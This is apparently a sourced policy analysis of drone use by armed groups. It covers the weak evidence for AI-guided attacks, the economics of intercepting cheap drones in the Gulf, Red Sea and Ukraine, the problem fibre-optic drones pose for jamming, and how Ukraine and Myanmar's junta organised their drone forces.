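An armed group could be using AI-guided drones without anyone having shown it. A successful FPV attack destroys the small computer that ran the software. Investigators may learn little even from an intact drone, because cameras and small computers have many ordinary uses, and the files that would distinguish tracking software from plain flight software may be encrypted, damaged or wiped.

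There are also few investigators, and they have few drones to examine. The Guardian's *Jihadist violence in Nigeria and DRC rose sharply last year* (2026) cites ACLED's count of 16 drone incidents involving ISWAP since 2014, of which ten were attacks. Ukraine films more strikes than that in an average 15 minutes. The Monitoring Team relies on what governments tell it, and a government that has just lost a base may never recover the drone or prefer not to discuss it.

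The lack of published proof that a group has used AI-guided drones is stronger evidence against such use when investigators were more likely to find proof. Suppose the chance that a group had used them was 50% before anyone looked. If investigators had a 20% chance of finding and publishing proof of any use, finding none lowers the chance of use only to 44%. If they had a 60% chance, it lowers the chance of use to 29%. These numbers are illustrative, but ISWAP is probably closer to the first case and the Houthis to the second. Even for the Houthis, the search has a large gap, because investigators mostly examine cargoes bound for Yemen and would miss software that technicians install after the parts arrive.

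### Who gains from overstating

Officials of a weak state can benefit from making an enemy seem frightening, because it helps them explain a lost base or justify a request for equipment. At the Security Council's February meeting, according to the United Nations' *Terrorists’ Use of Emerging Technologies Poses Evolving Threat to International Peace, Stability* (2026), the Congolese representative, speaking also for Somalia and Liberia, asked for more technical assistance against terrorists' use of new technology. The need is real, but it gives nobody a reason to distinguish carefully between a chatbot and a guided drone. The UN's summary of the meeting lists drones and "advanced" AI together, so people can easily merge them when retelling it. Officials can also have a motive to understate the threat, as Mexico's defence secretary may have had when he played down the El Rosario drones.

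Companies that sell defences against drones benefit if buyers believe that jammers no longer work and that they need something newer. Armed groups also benefit from this belief. The Policy Center describes JNIM's drone videos as often imitating footage of state air strikes to assert dominance. A group that persuaded soldiers that its drones choose their own victims might get them to abandon an outpost without launching a drone. But a group with software that really worked would have a reason to keep quiet about it, so that the army kept relying on its jammers. A group's silence is therefore no better evidence of what its drones can do than its boasts would be.

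### What would count as proof

The clearest proof would be a recovered drone with a documented chain of custody, in which named investigators found targeting software connected to the flight controls. They would need to publish enough detail for other specialists to check the finding. Conflict Armament Research's report on the Houthis' hydrogen cylinders, which was clear about what was missing, is a good model.

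Recordings of an attack could also be persuasive, but they would have to show a drone with no cable following a moving target after its radio link had gone dead. A hit on a parked truck or a building would not be enough, since a drone can fly to a set point without recognising anything. A seized workshop with local training images and records of test flights would be stronger evidence, because it would show a programme and not just a single purchase. To show that a drone had chosen its own target, investigators would also have to rule out that a pilot had locked on to the target before the link failed, which may be impossible from wreckage alone.

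As of December 2026, nobody has published proof of this kind for any of these groups. The best-supported view is that people still fly the groups' short-range attack drones, that some groups in the Sahel have turned to cable control to defeat jamming, and that AI helps some groups mainly by giving advice. At least one Mexican cartel also planned to use cable. It would still be surprising if no group had tried terminal guidance, since target-holding is easy to obtain and, according to Al Jazeera, ACLED counted 469 armed groups that had used a drone at least once in five years. More likely than not, at least one of them has used target-holding in an attack. Regular use is much less certain, and there is no good reason yet to think that any of these groups relies on drones that choose their own targets.

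## What it costs to stop a cheap drone

Even a drone that never reaches its target can hurt a government if shooting it down costs much more than building it did. Analysts measure this with the cost-exchange ratio, which is what the defender spends to stop one drone divided by what the drone cost:

cost-exchange ratio = (interceptors fired per drone × price of one interceptor) ÷ price of the drone

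In March 2026 Iran answered American and Israeli air strikes by sending waves of Shahed drones at the Gulf states, which fired Patriot missiles at some of them. The Egmont Institute estimates that a Patriot missile costs roughly $4 million and a Shahed about $50,000, so firing one missile at a drone costs 80 times as much as the drone, and firing two costs 160 times as much. Crews often fire two at a ballistic missile, according to Newswav's *Missile interceptions in Middle East conflict drive soaring defence costs*, but a Shahed is so slow that one should usually be enough.

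Published estimates of the ratio between the cost of an interception and the cost of the drone vary widely. Analysts in Middle East Eye's *Iranian drones cost a fraction of air defences* put it at 20 to 1. A drone manufacturer quoted in Arab News' *What cost-effective options do Gulf states have to counter the drone menace?* guessed between 10 to 1 and 70 to 1. The Egmont brief goes as high as 600 to 1, which is hard to believe for drones. That is roughly the ratio between the cost of a THAAD interceptor, at nearly $13 million, and a $20,000 Shahed, but THAAD works only against ballistic missiles, at altitudes far above any Shahed.

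### When a shot is worth its price

Peter Mitchell, an air defence officer in the US Army, argues in Modern War Institute's *The Indispensable Interceptor* that the price of the incoming weapon is the wrong comparison. What matters is the loss that the interceptor prevents. As a simple rule, a shot pays when

chance that the shot stops the drone × chance that the drone would otherwise hit × damage from a hit > price of the shot

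On 10 March an Iranian drone started a fire at the Ruwais industrial complex in Abu Dhabi, and the state oil company shut the country's largest refinery as a precaution. The refinery can process 922,000 barrels a day. If it earns $10 a barrel (an illustrative margin), a ten-day shutdown at full capacity costs about $92 million before repairs. If an approaching drone has a one-in-five chance of causing such a shutdown, the expected damage is about $18 million. A $4 million missile that works nine times in ten prevents $16.6 million of that damage, about four times the missile's price, even though the missile costs 80 times as much as the drone.

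Firing a second missile at the same time would cost another $4 million and prevent an average of $1.7 million in further damage, because it helps only if the first one misses. A crew with enough time should wait to see whether the first missile hits.

Suppose a quadcopter is hovering over a village police post. The 221 incidents that NCITE researchers counted in Mexico killed 77 people, or about one for every three incidents. At that rate, if the government values preventing a death at $1 million (American agencies use more than ten times as much, and poorer governments often much less), the expected loss is about $350,000 plus damage to the building. A Patriot missile would not be worth firing. A $3,000 interceptor drone would cost far less than the expected loss, but nobody in the village has one.

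The rule assumes that the defender can afford the shot and has more missiles. In the Gulf, the supply of missiles was a tighter limit than money. American media reported worries about interceptor shortages less than two days into the war, and factories make 500 to 650 of the newest Patriot missiles a year, according to Norsk Luftvern's *Air Defense Systems Cost Database* (2026). The US government has signed a contract to raise production to 2,000 a year over seven years.

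When missiles are scarce, the damage a missile could have prevented later is a better argument against firing it at a drone than the 80 to 1 cost ratio. Ukraine shot down 26 Russian ballistic and hypersonic missiles between September and November 2026, only 8% of the total, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Ukraine intercepted only 8% of Russian ballistic missiles in recent months* (2026). Few weapons other than the Patriot can stop a ballistic missile, so using one on a Shahed might mean Ukraine loses a power station a week later.

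### The layers of defence

Jamming is the cheapest way to stop small drones. Jammers like those photographed with Mexican cartel members cost about $20,000 for a hand-held model and $100,000 for a more sophisticated system, according to DroneXL (2025). Once a defender has a jammer, stopping another drone costs almost nothing. Russian jammers brought down nearly a third of Jajcay's flights in Ukraine. But jamming can also disrupt nearby phones and air traffic, and portable equipment needs charging. Spain spent almost €4 million on anti-drone kits for its prisons, and the kits run for only five hours at a time, according to El Español's *Interior gasta casi 4 millones en maletas antidrones para las cárceles* (2026).

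Ukraine's mobile fire groups, small teams with guns on trucks, and its interceptor drones together stop most slow drones, according to Zoria (2026), in *Ukraine's sky has two kinds of threats now*. Ammunition is cheap, but a machine gun reaches only a kilometre or two, so a country needs many teams and enough warning to get them under the drone's path.

Lasers and microwave weapons could have the lowest price per shot. Mitchell puts a laser shot at less than $10. On the nights of 25 and 26 August 2026, near the border with the Mexican state of Tamaulipas, US forces used a laser to disable three drones that migrant smugglers had been using to watch the authorities (Navarrete Lezama, 2026, *Despliega Defensa 165 equipos antidrón en frontera*). The price per shot excludes the weapon itself, and the US Army paid about $66 million for four prototype microwave weapons in 2023. A laser also has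 to stay aimed at one drone for several seconds, and fog, rain and dust weaken it.

Missiles have the longest range and are the only good defence against fast weapons. Not all of them cost millions. In Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukrainian P1-Sun drones intercept more than 3,000 Shahed-type drones* (2026), Hanna Hvozdiar, an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister, puts the price of a cheap interceptor missile at $20,000 to $30,000. Western manufacturers are also moving towards cheaper weapons. According to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Counter-UAS*, one manufacturer paid for its own trial of a cheaper weapon for the Typhoon fighter because it expects air forces to want it.

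Nets over roads and roofs over trenches cost little and work even if nobody spots the drone first, though they protect only what is under them. Armies can harden their bases this way, but CSIS's *Illicit Innovation* points out that this does little for villages that criminals bomb to extort or intimidate.

Finally, the defender can attack the launch site. One successful strike on a store of drones may make hundreds of interceptions unnecessary, and the radars that track incoming weapons can also show where they came from. Such strikes work best against large drones and the workshops that make them. An FPV pilot who leaves on a motorbike is very hard to hit. Even against the Houthis, who have workshops, the American bombing campaign of 2025 reportedly cost more than $1 billion and did only limited damage.

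### Interceptor drones reverse the ratio

Ukraine's interceptor drones cost between $2,000 and $5,000, depending on the model and the source. A pilot flies the interceptor into the other drone, often with help from software in the final approach. Ukraine destroyed 1,704 Shaheds in January 2026, then a record, and interceptor drones brought down 70% of them, according to figures from The Economist cited in DroneXL's *Ukraine is scaling up interceptor drones* (2026). An air force colonel quoted in C-UAS Hub's *Ukrainian interceptor drones now down 30% of Russian air targets* gave a share of 30% for air targets in general.

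Ukraine's National Security and Defense Council reports that more than 60% of interceptor missions succeed. Hvozdiar says the interceptors let Ukraine stop up to 90% of Shaheds. Both figures can be true because a defender who misses can often try again. If each attempt were independent, two attempts at 60% would stop 84% of drones and three would stop 94%.

If 60% of interceptors succeed, a defender uses about 1.7 for each drone stopped. At $3,000 each, that costs about $5,000, a tenth of the price of a $50,000 Shahed. President Zelensky gives a higher figure in razomua.media's *Ukraine 400 Times More Effective at Intercepting "Shaheds"*, about $10,000 per Shahed destroyed, perhaps because it includes other costs. At that figure, Russia would still be spending $5 for every $1 Ukraine spends.

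Supply has changed as much as price. According to Just Security, Ukrainian firms were building up to 1,000 interceptor drones a day by early 2026, more than the number of new Patriot missiles produced worldwide in a year.

Russia has responded with faster, jet-powered Shaheds. *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026) traces this change through the year's launches. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defense intercepted more than 8,000 air targets in October* (2026) lists 2,688 jet-powered Shaheds, or 38%, among the roughly 7,100 attack drones and decoys that Ukraine stopped that month. The share was about 54% in the week of 22 to 28 November, based on counts in h.ua's *Українські сили оборони знешкодили 83% російських БпЛА за тиждень 22–28 листопада* (2026).

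Jet-powered Shaheds get through more often than slower drones. Ukraine stopped 77% of the jets that week and 91% of the slower drones, so 255 jets got through, compared with about 70 slower drones (Vivdych, 2026, *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week*). By early December Ukraine was stopping 80% of the jets, and its commander-in-chief, Mykhailo Drapatyi, called the remaining 20% "a bloody awful situation" (Fenbert, 2026, *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says*). A jet presumably costs Russia more than a propeller drone, so the interceptors have at least made attacks more expensive. Most armed groups could not switch to jets as Russia has, but a group backed by Iran might, since Iran fired jet-powered Shaheds at the United Arab Emirates (UAE) in March.

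Other countries may not be able to buy interceptor drones at Ukrainian prices. The magazine article *$6m fireworks* reports that the Ukrainian army pays $2,500 for each one and predicts that other countries will pay more. Spain's navy is paying €1.15 million for 20, or €57,500 each, according to El Español's *Destinus consigue un contrato con la Armada española* (2026). The contract may well cover more than the drones, but at that price and a 60% success rate, the defender again pays about twice what a Shahed costs to stop one.

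The size of the target matters even more. The table assumes that interceptor drones succeed 60% of the time and that every missile hits, and it converts the Spanish price to about $65,000. The jammer costs $20,000 and is assumed, for illustration, to stop 100 drones before it wears out.

| Defence | Cost per drone stopped | Ratio against a $50,000 Shahed | Ratio against a $500 FPV |
|---|---|---|---|
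| Patriot missile | $4,000,000 | 80 to 1 | 8,000 to 1 |
| Cheap interceptor missile | $25,000 | 0.5 to 1 | 50 to 1 |
| Interceptor drone, Spanish price | about $110,000 | about 2 to 1 | about 220 to 1 |
| Interceptor drone, Ukrainian price | $5,000 | 0.1 to 1 | 10 to 1 |
| Jammer | $200 | not comparable | 0.4 to 1 |

Interceptor drones now cost less than the long-range drones that the Houthis fly, but not less than the small drones that cartels and most insurgents use. The jammer is the only defence in the table that costs less than an FPV drone.

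### The Red Sea, 2023 to 2025

The US Navy began shooting down Houthi drones and missiles in October 2023 and later defended merchant ships in the Red Sea and the Gulf of Aden. In January 2025 Vice Admiral Brendan McLane, who commanded its surface ships, said they had fired nearly 400 munitions over 15 months. These included 120 SM-2 missiles, 80 SM-6 missiles and 160 shells from the ships' main guns.

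At about $2 million for each SM-2 and $4.3 million for each SM-6, the missiles of those two types cost nearly $600 million. The unsigned online article *six percent* estimates that all Red Sea interceptors cost more than $1 billion, which is plausible, but the source is weak. In April 2024 the Navy secretary told senators that the service had to replace almost $1 billion of munitions, including those used to defend Israel against Iran and to strike Yemen.

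The 80 SM-6s are about eight months of production if the article's figure of 125 a year is right. The ships evidently tried to save missiles, since they fired so many gun rounds. American jets later used guided rockets that cost around $30,000 each.

There is no public interception rate for the whole campaign. No Houthi weapon is known to have hit an American warship, but the Houthis damaged many merchant ships and sank four, two in 2024 and two in July 2025, after a truce had ended their fight with the US Navy.

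Most shipping companies had meanwhile sent their ships around Africa rather than rely on the Navy's protection. Egypt's income from the Suez Canal fell from about $10 billion in 2023 to about $4 billion in 2024. Egypt wasn't fighting the Houthis, yet it lost several times any estimate of what the Navy spent on interceptors. By Mitchell's standard the missiles were worth firing, since each destroyer costs about $2.5 billion and carries some 300 people. But the Houthis could lose nearly every drone they sent at a warship and still keep merchant ships away from the canal.

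### The Gulf in spring 2026

The UAE took the largest share of Iran's attacks. CSIS's *Unpacking Iran's Drone Campaign in the Gulf* counts 1,422 drones and 246 missiles detected there between 1 and 8 March. Detections alone don't give an interception rate. The Egmont brief says only that the interceptors dealt with most of the incoming waves, but that enough got through to shut the refinery at Ruwais.

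The UAE reported intercepting nearly 200 missiles. Newswav estimates that this could have cost close to $1.5 billion, assuming two Patriot interceptors per missile. Firing one Patriot at every Iranian drone would have cost another $5.7 billion and used more than two years of Patriot production. The drones would have cost Iran about $71 million.

That almost certainly did not happen. *$6m fireworks* put the combined bill for interceptors at a minimum of $5.1 billion in March. The UAE alone would have spent more than that if it had fired one Patriot at each drone. The estimate is rough and it is unclear what date it runs to, but it suggests that defenders brought down most drones with something cheaper. The famous cost ratio of 80 to 1 therefore applies to the worst shots of the war, and probably not to the typical one.

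Cheap interceptor drones would have cut the bill to some $7 million at Ukrainian prices, since stopping 1,422 drones at a 60% success rate would take about 2,400 of them. Gulf states quickly saw their value, and Ukrainian specialists went to Qatar, Saudi Arabia and the UAE to help with air defence. Saudi Arabia has needed that defence again this autumn in its war with the Houthis.

Crowded skies also cause accidents that no cost-exchange ratio includes. Kuwait's air defences shot down three American F-15E fighters after mistaking them for attackers.

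### Paying for cover everywhere

According to CSIS, a cheap interceptor needs trained crews in dedicated units, radar and acoustic sensors, software that combines their signals, links that survive jamming, and constant updates. UNITED24 Media's *Russia Sends Hundreds of Drones and Missiles at Ukraine a Day* shows that Ukraine has deployed all of this across the country, along with fighter aircraft and airborne radar. Most of these costs are the same whether ten drones come in a year or ten thousand. Ukraine can spread them over thousands of interceptions a month, but a fragile state facing a few dozen attacks scattered over a large territory would pay far more per interception.

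Mali's army faces drones from both JNIM and the Azawad Liberation Front, and the country spends around $1 billion a year on its military. If one team with a small radar could protect everything within 10 km, which is optimistic against small, low-flying drones, covering Mali's 1.24 million square kilometres would take almost 4,000 teams. At an illustrative $200,000 a year for each team's pay, vehicle and equipment, they would cost nearly $800 million a year. The Egmont brief counts 484 drone strikes in all of Africa's conflicts in 2024, including those by governments. Even if all of them had happened in Mali, the teams would have cost more than $1.6 million per strike.

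The government would not need to guard empty desert. A hundred teams around the main bases and towns would cost $20 million, about 2% of the budget, and would probably be worth the money. But they would protect the places where the government is already strongest, and leave the villages between the bases, where its control is most in doubt, as exposed as before.

Colombia made much the same choice when it spent $25 million on anti-drone systems for its military bases. Mexico has 165 sets of anti-drone equipment on its northern border, according to its defence secretary, Ricardo Trevilla, or about one for every 19 km of the 3,150 km border. In March, Valverde (2026) reported in *Mexico to Deploy Counter-Drone Systems for 2026 World Cup* that the defence ministry also planned to protect stadiums and fan zones in three cities during the tournament. The worst-hit villages are in the hills of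 Michoacán and Guerrero, far from both the border and the stadiums. In 2025, Michoacán had an 18-member bomb squad for the whole state.

How well the equipment works is in dispute. Trevilla reported a fall in attacks but gave neither figures nor a period for it, according to Aristegui Noticias' *Defensa reconoce amenaza nacional por ataques con drones* (2026). In Rodríguez's *México, sin tecnología para atacar narcodrones* (2026), the security consultant David Saucedo tells El Universal that no Mexican authority is fighting the problem or has the technology to do so. He overstates it, since the 165 sets exist, but he may be right about the places where people are being bombed. The same article says that a 2023 reform, which allows up to 60 years in prison for criminals who use drones, is a dead letter.

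Regional figures don't show whether attacks fell in Mexico. According to *Drones are becoming organized crime's weapon of choice in Latin America* (Amaya, 2026), the conflict monitor ACLED counted about 670 armed-drone events in Latin America from 2018 to August 2026, more than 72% of them since the start of 2025. That is an average of at least 24 a month since then, but many were in Colombia, so attacks could have risen across the region while falling in Mexico.

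Placing jammers across the countryside would not solve the problem either. Henry Ziemer, the CSIS analyst who wrote *Illicit Innovation*, thinks it would cost too much, cut off civilian communications and interfere with air travel. He told Texas Public Radio that Mexico would find it next to impossible to jam the cartels' drones without severely disrupting ordinary life (KEDT, 2026). He also worries that equipment handed out widely would end up with the criminals.

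### When jamming stops working

Poor governments usually start with jamming, as Myanmar's junta did, because it is the only layer of defence that is both cheap to buy and almost free to use. But drones controlled through fibre-optic cable have no radio link to jam, and terminal guidance takes over on the last stretch of the flight, where a jammer beside the target would otherwise be most effective.

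Suppose 100 FPVs attack a base over a year, and the base has a $20,000 jammer that stops every drone with a radio link. If all of them use radio, the defence costs $200 per drone. If 70 use cable, the share that Ukraine's National Guard reached, the base also needs interceptor drones, which cost about $5,000 for each cable drone stopped. The total cost rises from $20,000 to $370,000, or $3,700 per attacking drone. The attacker spends only about $200 extra on each cable, or $14,000 in all. Even at the much higher cable prices of 2026, this would still favour the attacker, since FPVs in a guerrilla war rarely need 50 km of cable.

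The base also needs new sensors, because cheap radio detectors can't find a drone that sends no signals. Radar can, but it costs more and takes more training to use. So the change raises both the price of each interception and the fixed cost that fragile states already struggle to pay.

There is no published proof that any armed group uses terminal guidance, so drones controlled by fiber-optic cable are the more immediate problem, in Mali and perhaps soon in Mexico. Many of the counter-drone sets that Mexico has bought since 2025 would be much less useful against the drones that soldiers seized near El Rosario, if those sets rely mainly on jamming. *Fiber-optic drones seized in Sinaloa raise concerns in Mexico* (Corpi, 2026) reports that the government is responding by building surveillance drones. These won't stop an FPV drone in flight, but they may help soldiers find its pilot.

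## How governments regain the advantage: Ukraine and Myanmar

Governments can do more about cheap drones than buy defences. Ukraine's government took its amateur drone pilots into the army, which now uses the skills they had taught themselves. Myanmar's military rulers lost much of the country to opponents who used drones better than they did. They then bought thousands of drones, jammed their opponents' drones and took back some of the territory. They also had a lot of help unrelated to drones, so Myanmar's case is harder to interpret than Ukraine's.

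### Ukraine's volunteers become soldiers

After Russia seized Crimea in 2014, Ukrainian volunteers crowdfunded hobby drones and flew them to help the army. The military later absorbed their group, Aerorozvidka ("aerial reconnaissance"), as 19FortyFive's *Meet Aerorozvidka, Ukraine's Volunteer Drone Warriors* describes. According to a 2022 press article copied onto Belegger.nl, a Dutch investors' forum, a defence minister disbanded the unit in 2019, and the military hastily revived it in October 2021, when a Russian invasion looked likely. Even then it got few drones through official purchasing.

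When Russia invaded in February 2022, Aerorozvidka organised every drone owner it could find and passed what they saw to a situation centre in Kyiv. Many of these people later enlisted or signed contracts, according to the Ukrainian technology site AIN.UA (2022). In April a member of the group told Business Insider, "Now, we are all soldiers, but our roots are very different" (*'We Are All Soldiers Now'*, 2022).

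Magyar's Birds is the unit that rose furthest. Its founder, the businessman Robert Brovdi, joined the Territorial Defence Forces, Ukraine's locally raised reserve, in February 2022 and became a platoon commander. According to MilitaryLand's *Madyar’s Birds unit becomes a brigade*, he turned to aerial reconnaissance on the Kherson front that spring, and his team became a battalion in January 2024, a regiment that June and a brigade on the last day of the year. In June 2025 a presidential decree, reported in Militarnyi's *Robert “Magyar” Brovdi to lead the Unmanned Systems Forces*, put him in command of that force, the separate branch Ukraine had created for drones a year earlier. His old brigade moved into the branch in September 2025, according to Protz (2025), in *Two top Ukrainian drone units complete transfer from Ground Forces*. The brigade's next commander, Andrii Klymenko, is a former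 taekwondo world champion who had volunteered as a rifleman. The Unmanned Systems Forces say he was the first junior lieutenant to command a brigade in the army's modern history.

The army also built its own drone units. In 2023 it formed about 60 strike companies and separate groups, some inside ordinary brigades, and later enlarged the best of them, according to *Russia's War in Ukraine*, a brief from the Estonian defence think tank ICDS. The new branch made up only 2% of Ukraine's defence forces when MilitaryLand's *The drone force continues to expand* appeared, and Brovdi wanted at least 5%.

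Some of these promotions may have been about control as much as talent. OSW's *Game of drones* (2025), a study from a Polish government-funded institute, suggests that the army's commander-in-chief at first underrated drones and did not want to work with the branch's first head, an ambitious officer with his own following. Brovdi had no support in the defence establishment, so OSW thinks he would depend entirely on the commander-in-chief. If that is right, promoting Brovdi gave the army's leadership a hold over the country's most popular drone unit, which he had founded.

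### Who pays for the drones

In 2022 donors paid for many of the drones that the state did not supply. One foundation, Come Back Alive, bought more than 3,000 for the armed forces in six months, according to Ukrainer's *Situational awareness*. They included 100 quadcopter sets at about $3,800 each, or just over 14 million hryvnias in total. By 2024 the defence ministry was delivering about 110,000 drones a month, more than 200 times the foundation's monthly average. Funding for sea drones also shifted from volunteers to the ministry and the intelligence services.

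For 2025 the state set aside a record 775 billion hryvnias, about $18.5 billion, for Ukrainian-made drones. A unit that gets most of its drones from the ministry has much less reason to answer to a donor. But the shift to ministry supply was incomplete. Ukraine built about 2.2 million drones in 2024, and the ministry delivered about 1.2 million in the first eleven months, so many probably still reached the front through other routes, such as brigades' own purchases and charities.

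The volunteers had also left the army with a jumble of equipment. OSW counts more than 250 drone models in the Unmanned Systems Forces alone. In December 2024 the government began requiring suppliers to certify their drones, which slowed deliveries and, in OSW's view, gave officials new opportunities for corruption. The ministry partly reversed course in June 2025 with an online platform through which brigades in key sectors order FPVs directly from a dozen or so state-approved makers, at the state's expense. The public sees little of the spending on drones, because only 15.4 billion of the 114 billion hryvnias in contracts signed in 2024 went through open tenders.

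Ukraine also rewards results. Under a points scheme piloted in 2024 and later extended, a unit submits video of a strike, officials check it, and the unit receives points to spend on drones and other equipment in a government-run online shop. This sends drones to the crews who use them best. Crews that hide their results get nothing, so the government also learns a lot about what each unit does. But crews have a reason to chase targets that score well, even when a duller job would help the infantry more.

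### What stays outside the Ukrainian state

Private drone assembly never stopped, and the government has good reason to tolerate it because home workshops are hard for Russia to bomb and can build what a particular unit wants. *Understanding the Military AI Ecosystem of Ukraine* describes how volunteers and private companies also led the country's work on military AI before the government set up its own divisions for it. The state permits this private work, but withdrawing permission after the war would be harder than granting it was.

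The pilots are probably the bigger worry. If Ukraine has around 900,000 people under arms, the Unmanned Systems Forces alone have some 18,000, and many more pilots serve in ordinary brigades. If one in a thousand of those 18,000 sold their skills to criminals or foreign armed groups, that would be 18 instructors, each able to train dozens of people. Ukraine can reduce this risk by offering its veterans better work. The number of newly registered aircraft makers, most of them drone firms, rose from 41 in 2022 to 183 in 2024, and such companies need pilots. But many of them depend on state orders, so a peace that ended the orders would put pilots and technicians out of work at about the same time.

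Leftover drones seem less dangerous than leftover rifles. A Kalashnikov works for decades, but drone batteries decay in storage and a radio link from last year may not get past this year's jammers. The explosives last much longer. Nobody can count the drones that people assembled at home from civilian parts, because no factory recorded them.

### Myanmar's resistance takes the lead

After its coup in February 2021, Myanmar's army killed more than 500 people while crushing protests. Young people fled the cities and formed militias called People's Defence Forces, many of them linked to a shadow National Unity Government. Some joined ethnic armies that had fought the state in the border regions for decades. *How Myanmar's War Became the World's Second Biggest Drone Fight* (Arnold, 2026), a paper for the London School of Economics, puts the army at 350,000 personnel and describes it as larger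 and better armed than all its opponents combined. The new militias had so few guns and so little ammunition that they relied at first on homemade bombs.

ACLED's *The war from the sky* (2025) dates the Myanmar resistance's first drone attack to December 2021, in the central region of Sagaing. Some fighters already knew how to fly farm drones, and others learned from online videos, including footage from Ukraine. The generals had jets that nobody could challenge and a few military drones for surveillance, so they saw little need for cheap ones.

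The drones let the militias hit outposts they could not have reached with roadside bombs and rifles. Videos of the attacks brought in recruits and donations. According to Su Mon Thant, an ACLED analyst cited in DW's *Myanmar's armed rebel groups lose edge in drone warfare* (2025), skill with drones also won the militias the respect and cooperation of the larger ethnic armies, which had the heavier weapons. This may have helped the militias as much as the bombing did.

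By 2023 the army had pulled back from some rural areas to fortified towns and highways. The militias could not pursue it there because they lacked artillery and ammunition, and the shadow government could not merge small local bands into larger formations. Stratsea's *Myanmar's Drone War* cites a May 2025 report that sorts the militias by how far they answer to the shadow government. Some belong to its military structure, while "autonomous" and "localized" ones raise their own money and take no orders from it. The shadow government was trying to do roughly what Ukraine had done with its volunteers, but it lacked the money to make joining worthwhile.

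### Operation 1027

On 27 October 2023 the Three Brotherhood Alliance ended an informal ceasefire and attacked in north-east Myanmar. The alliance consists of three ethnic armies, the Myanmar National Democratic Alliance Army (MNDAA), the Ta'ang National Liberation Army (TNLA) and the Arakan Army. Within three months it controlled a large part of northern Shan State, including the main trade corridor to China, according to the London think tank IISS (2024). ACLED's *Ahead of elections, Myanmar’s military capitalizes on foreign support* reports that 28 towns in northern Shan and the neighbouring Mandalay region were captured in the whole campaign.

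The army had spent decades fortifying hilltops and towns in this area, and the ethnic armies had no jets or heavy artillery to break through with. They bought farm drones in bulk and sent many at once. The bombing discouraged counterattacks and wore down the garrisons until infantry could overrun them. Arnold thinks the ethnic armies probably dropped more than 20,000 bombs during the operation. In Kayah State, resistance fighters took the town of Shadaw without a firefight or a casualty, which ACLED attributes to drones.

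Other groups attacked while the army was struggling, and the resistance seized nearly a hundred towns in the first eight months of 2024. By the end of the year, the military had stable control of only 21% of the country, according to a BBC estimate that Arnold quotes.

Drones were one of several reasons the offensive succeeded. Three years of war had already depleted the army, and the attackers were among the best organised armed groups in Myanmar. They captured artillery and used it in the next attack. China also supported the offensive at first, largely out of anger that the regime had let online scam gangs flourish along the border, according to Arab News' *Myanmar army shifts to offense as resistance weakens in bloody civil war* (2026). The ethnic armies along that border depended on China for much of what they needed.

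### Second or third, and what the counts miss

ACLED ranks Myanmar third in the world for drone events, behind Ukraine and Russia. Arnold uses the same data but ranks Myanmar second, treating Ukraine and Russia as a single theatre.

ACLED's counting method matters more than the ranking. It records several drone strikes on the same place on the same day as one event, and it records a drone strike during a ground battle only as a battle. This explains how drones could drop some 20,000 bombs in a single offensive when the resistance's total since 2021 is only about 2,100 events. The figures therefore leave out much of the fighting in which drones mattered most, and they are better evidence of a trend in separate strikes than of how many drones each side flies.

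| Drone strike events recorded by ACLED | Resistance | Military |
|---|---|---|
| From the coup to about mid-2025 | over 2,100 | over 570 |
| Number of locations | over 600 | at least 340 |
| January 2024 | over 130 | 5 or 6 |
| February 2025 | under 40 | nearly 50 |

February 2025 was the first month in which the military's count was higher. Myanmar Peace Monitor's *Junta Drone Strikes Continue to Rise Across Myanmar* (2026) shows a wider gap, attributing 40 of 55 events between 1 January and 25 February 2026 to the military and 12 to the People's Defence Forces. It evidently records fewer events than ACLED, so only the proportions are worth comparing.

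### The military's counteroffensives

The generals began to catch up within months of Operation 1027. In November 2023 their leader, Min Aung Hlaing, toured Chinese drone manufacturers. The military introduced conscription in February 2024, bought 2,000 to 3,000 Chinese farm drones in mid-2024 and set up a drone directorate that July. For a while this had little visible effect at the front. Four fighters told Reuters they had seen only a handful of the new drones at a time.

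In the summer of 2025 the military retook several towns in Shan and Karenni (Kayah) states and reopened a highway to Thailand. Its night-vision drones slowed a Kachin assault on the northern town of Bhamo. Two of the three Brotherhood armies accepted ceasefires, and the military held an election that UN experts called neither free nor fair. In the spring of 2026 its troops stormed Falam, in the western hills, about a year after the resistance had captured it. *Misreading Myanmar's War* (Myers, 2026) cites the town as an example of how much the resistance had weakened. Falam fell even though, according to Chinland Guardian's *Women drone unit steps up FPV strikes in Falam township* (2026), a women-led drone unit had joined in dozens of FPV missions against the advancing columns in February.

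### Separating the causes

Jamming was the most direct countermeasure against the resistance's drones. The military put better jammers, many from Russia and China, at almost all its major bases and gave portable ones to troops in the field. ACLED describes a small group in Sagaing that returned to ground fighting after losing seven drones to jamming. But jamming is more useful for protecting bases and supply roads than for advancing. At Falam in 2025, the last garrison kept its jammers on while jets bombed the attackers around the clock, but the resistance took the base with small arms.

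The military's own drones help it as weapons and as scouts, though armed drones are a minor part of its air power. ACLED recorded 1,134 conventional air strikes between January and May 2025, up from 640 in the same months of 2024 and 197 in 2023. The air force struck about twice as often in those five months as the military's drones had since the coup. The effect of scouting is harder to measure. Reconnaissance drones increasingly guide the air strikes, and the generals now let junior commanders ask for air support directly, according to The Star's *Junta regains ground with drones, 'human waves'*. The drones may well have done more for the military by making its jets and artillery accurate than by dropping bombs.

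Conscription supplied the infantry for the counteroffensives. Arnold reports that they used more than 70,000 new conscripts, equal to a fifth of the army's strength at the time of the coup. Many were unwilling. A group run by former soldiers counted more than 2,000 soldiers, police and conscripts who defected, surrendered or were captured in the first nine months of 2025, a small loss compared with 70,000 recruits. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Myanmar’s Junta Forces Are Gaining Back Ground, Presaging Long-Term Quagmire* repeats the group's figure. Rebel fighters described waves of soldiers who kept coming after those in front of them had died, whereas the army had earlier been quick to run.

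Chinese pressure took some of the junta's opponents out of the war. By August 2024 the resistance was threatening Mandalay, the second-largest city, and China feared for its pipelines and investments if the army collapsed. It cut off arms and ammunition to the ethnic armies on its border and pushed them to make peace. The MNDAA signed a ceasefire in January 2025. In April it withdrew from Lashio, the main garrison town of northern Shan, and escorted the junta's troops in, so the junta regained the town through Chinese pressure rather than drones.

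The military had jets, jammers and drones everywhere, so comparing places gives some idea of what each cause contributed.

| Place | Ceasefire brokered by China | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Lashio | January 2025 | MNDAA handed it back |
| Nawnghkio | None yet | TNLA retreated in July 2025 under attack |
| Mogoke and Mongmit | October 2025 | TNLA agreed to hand them back |
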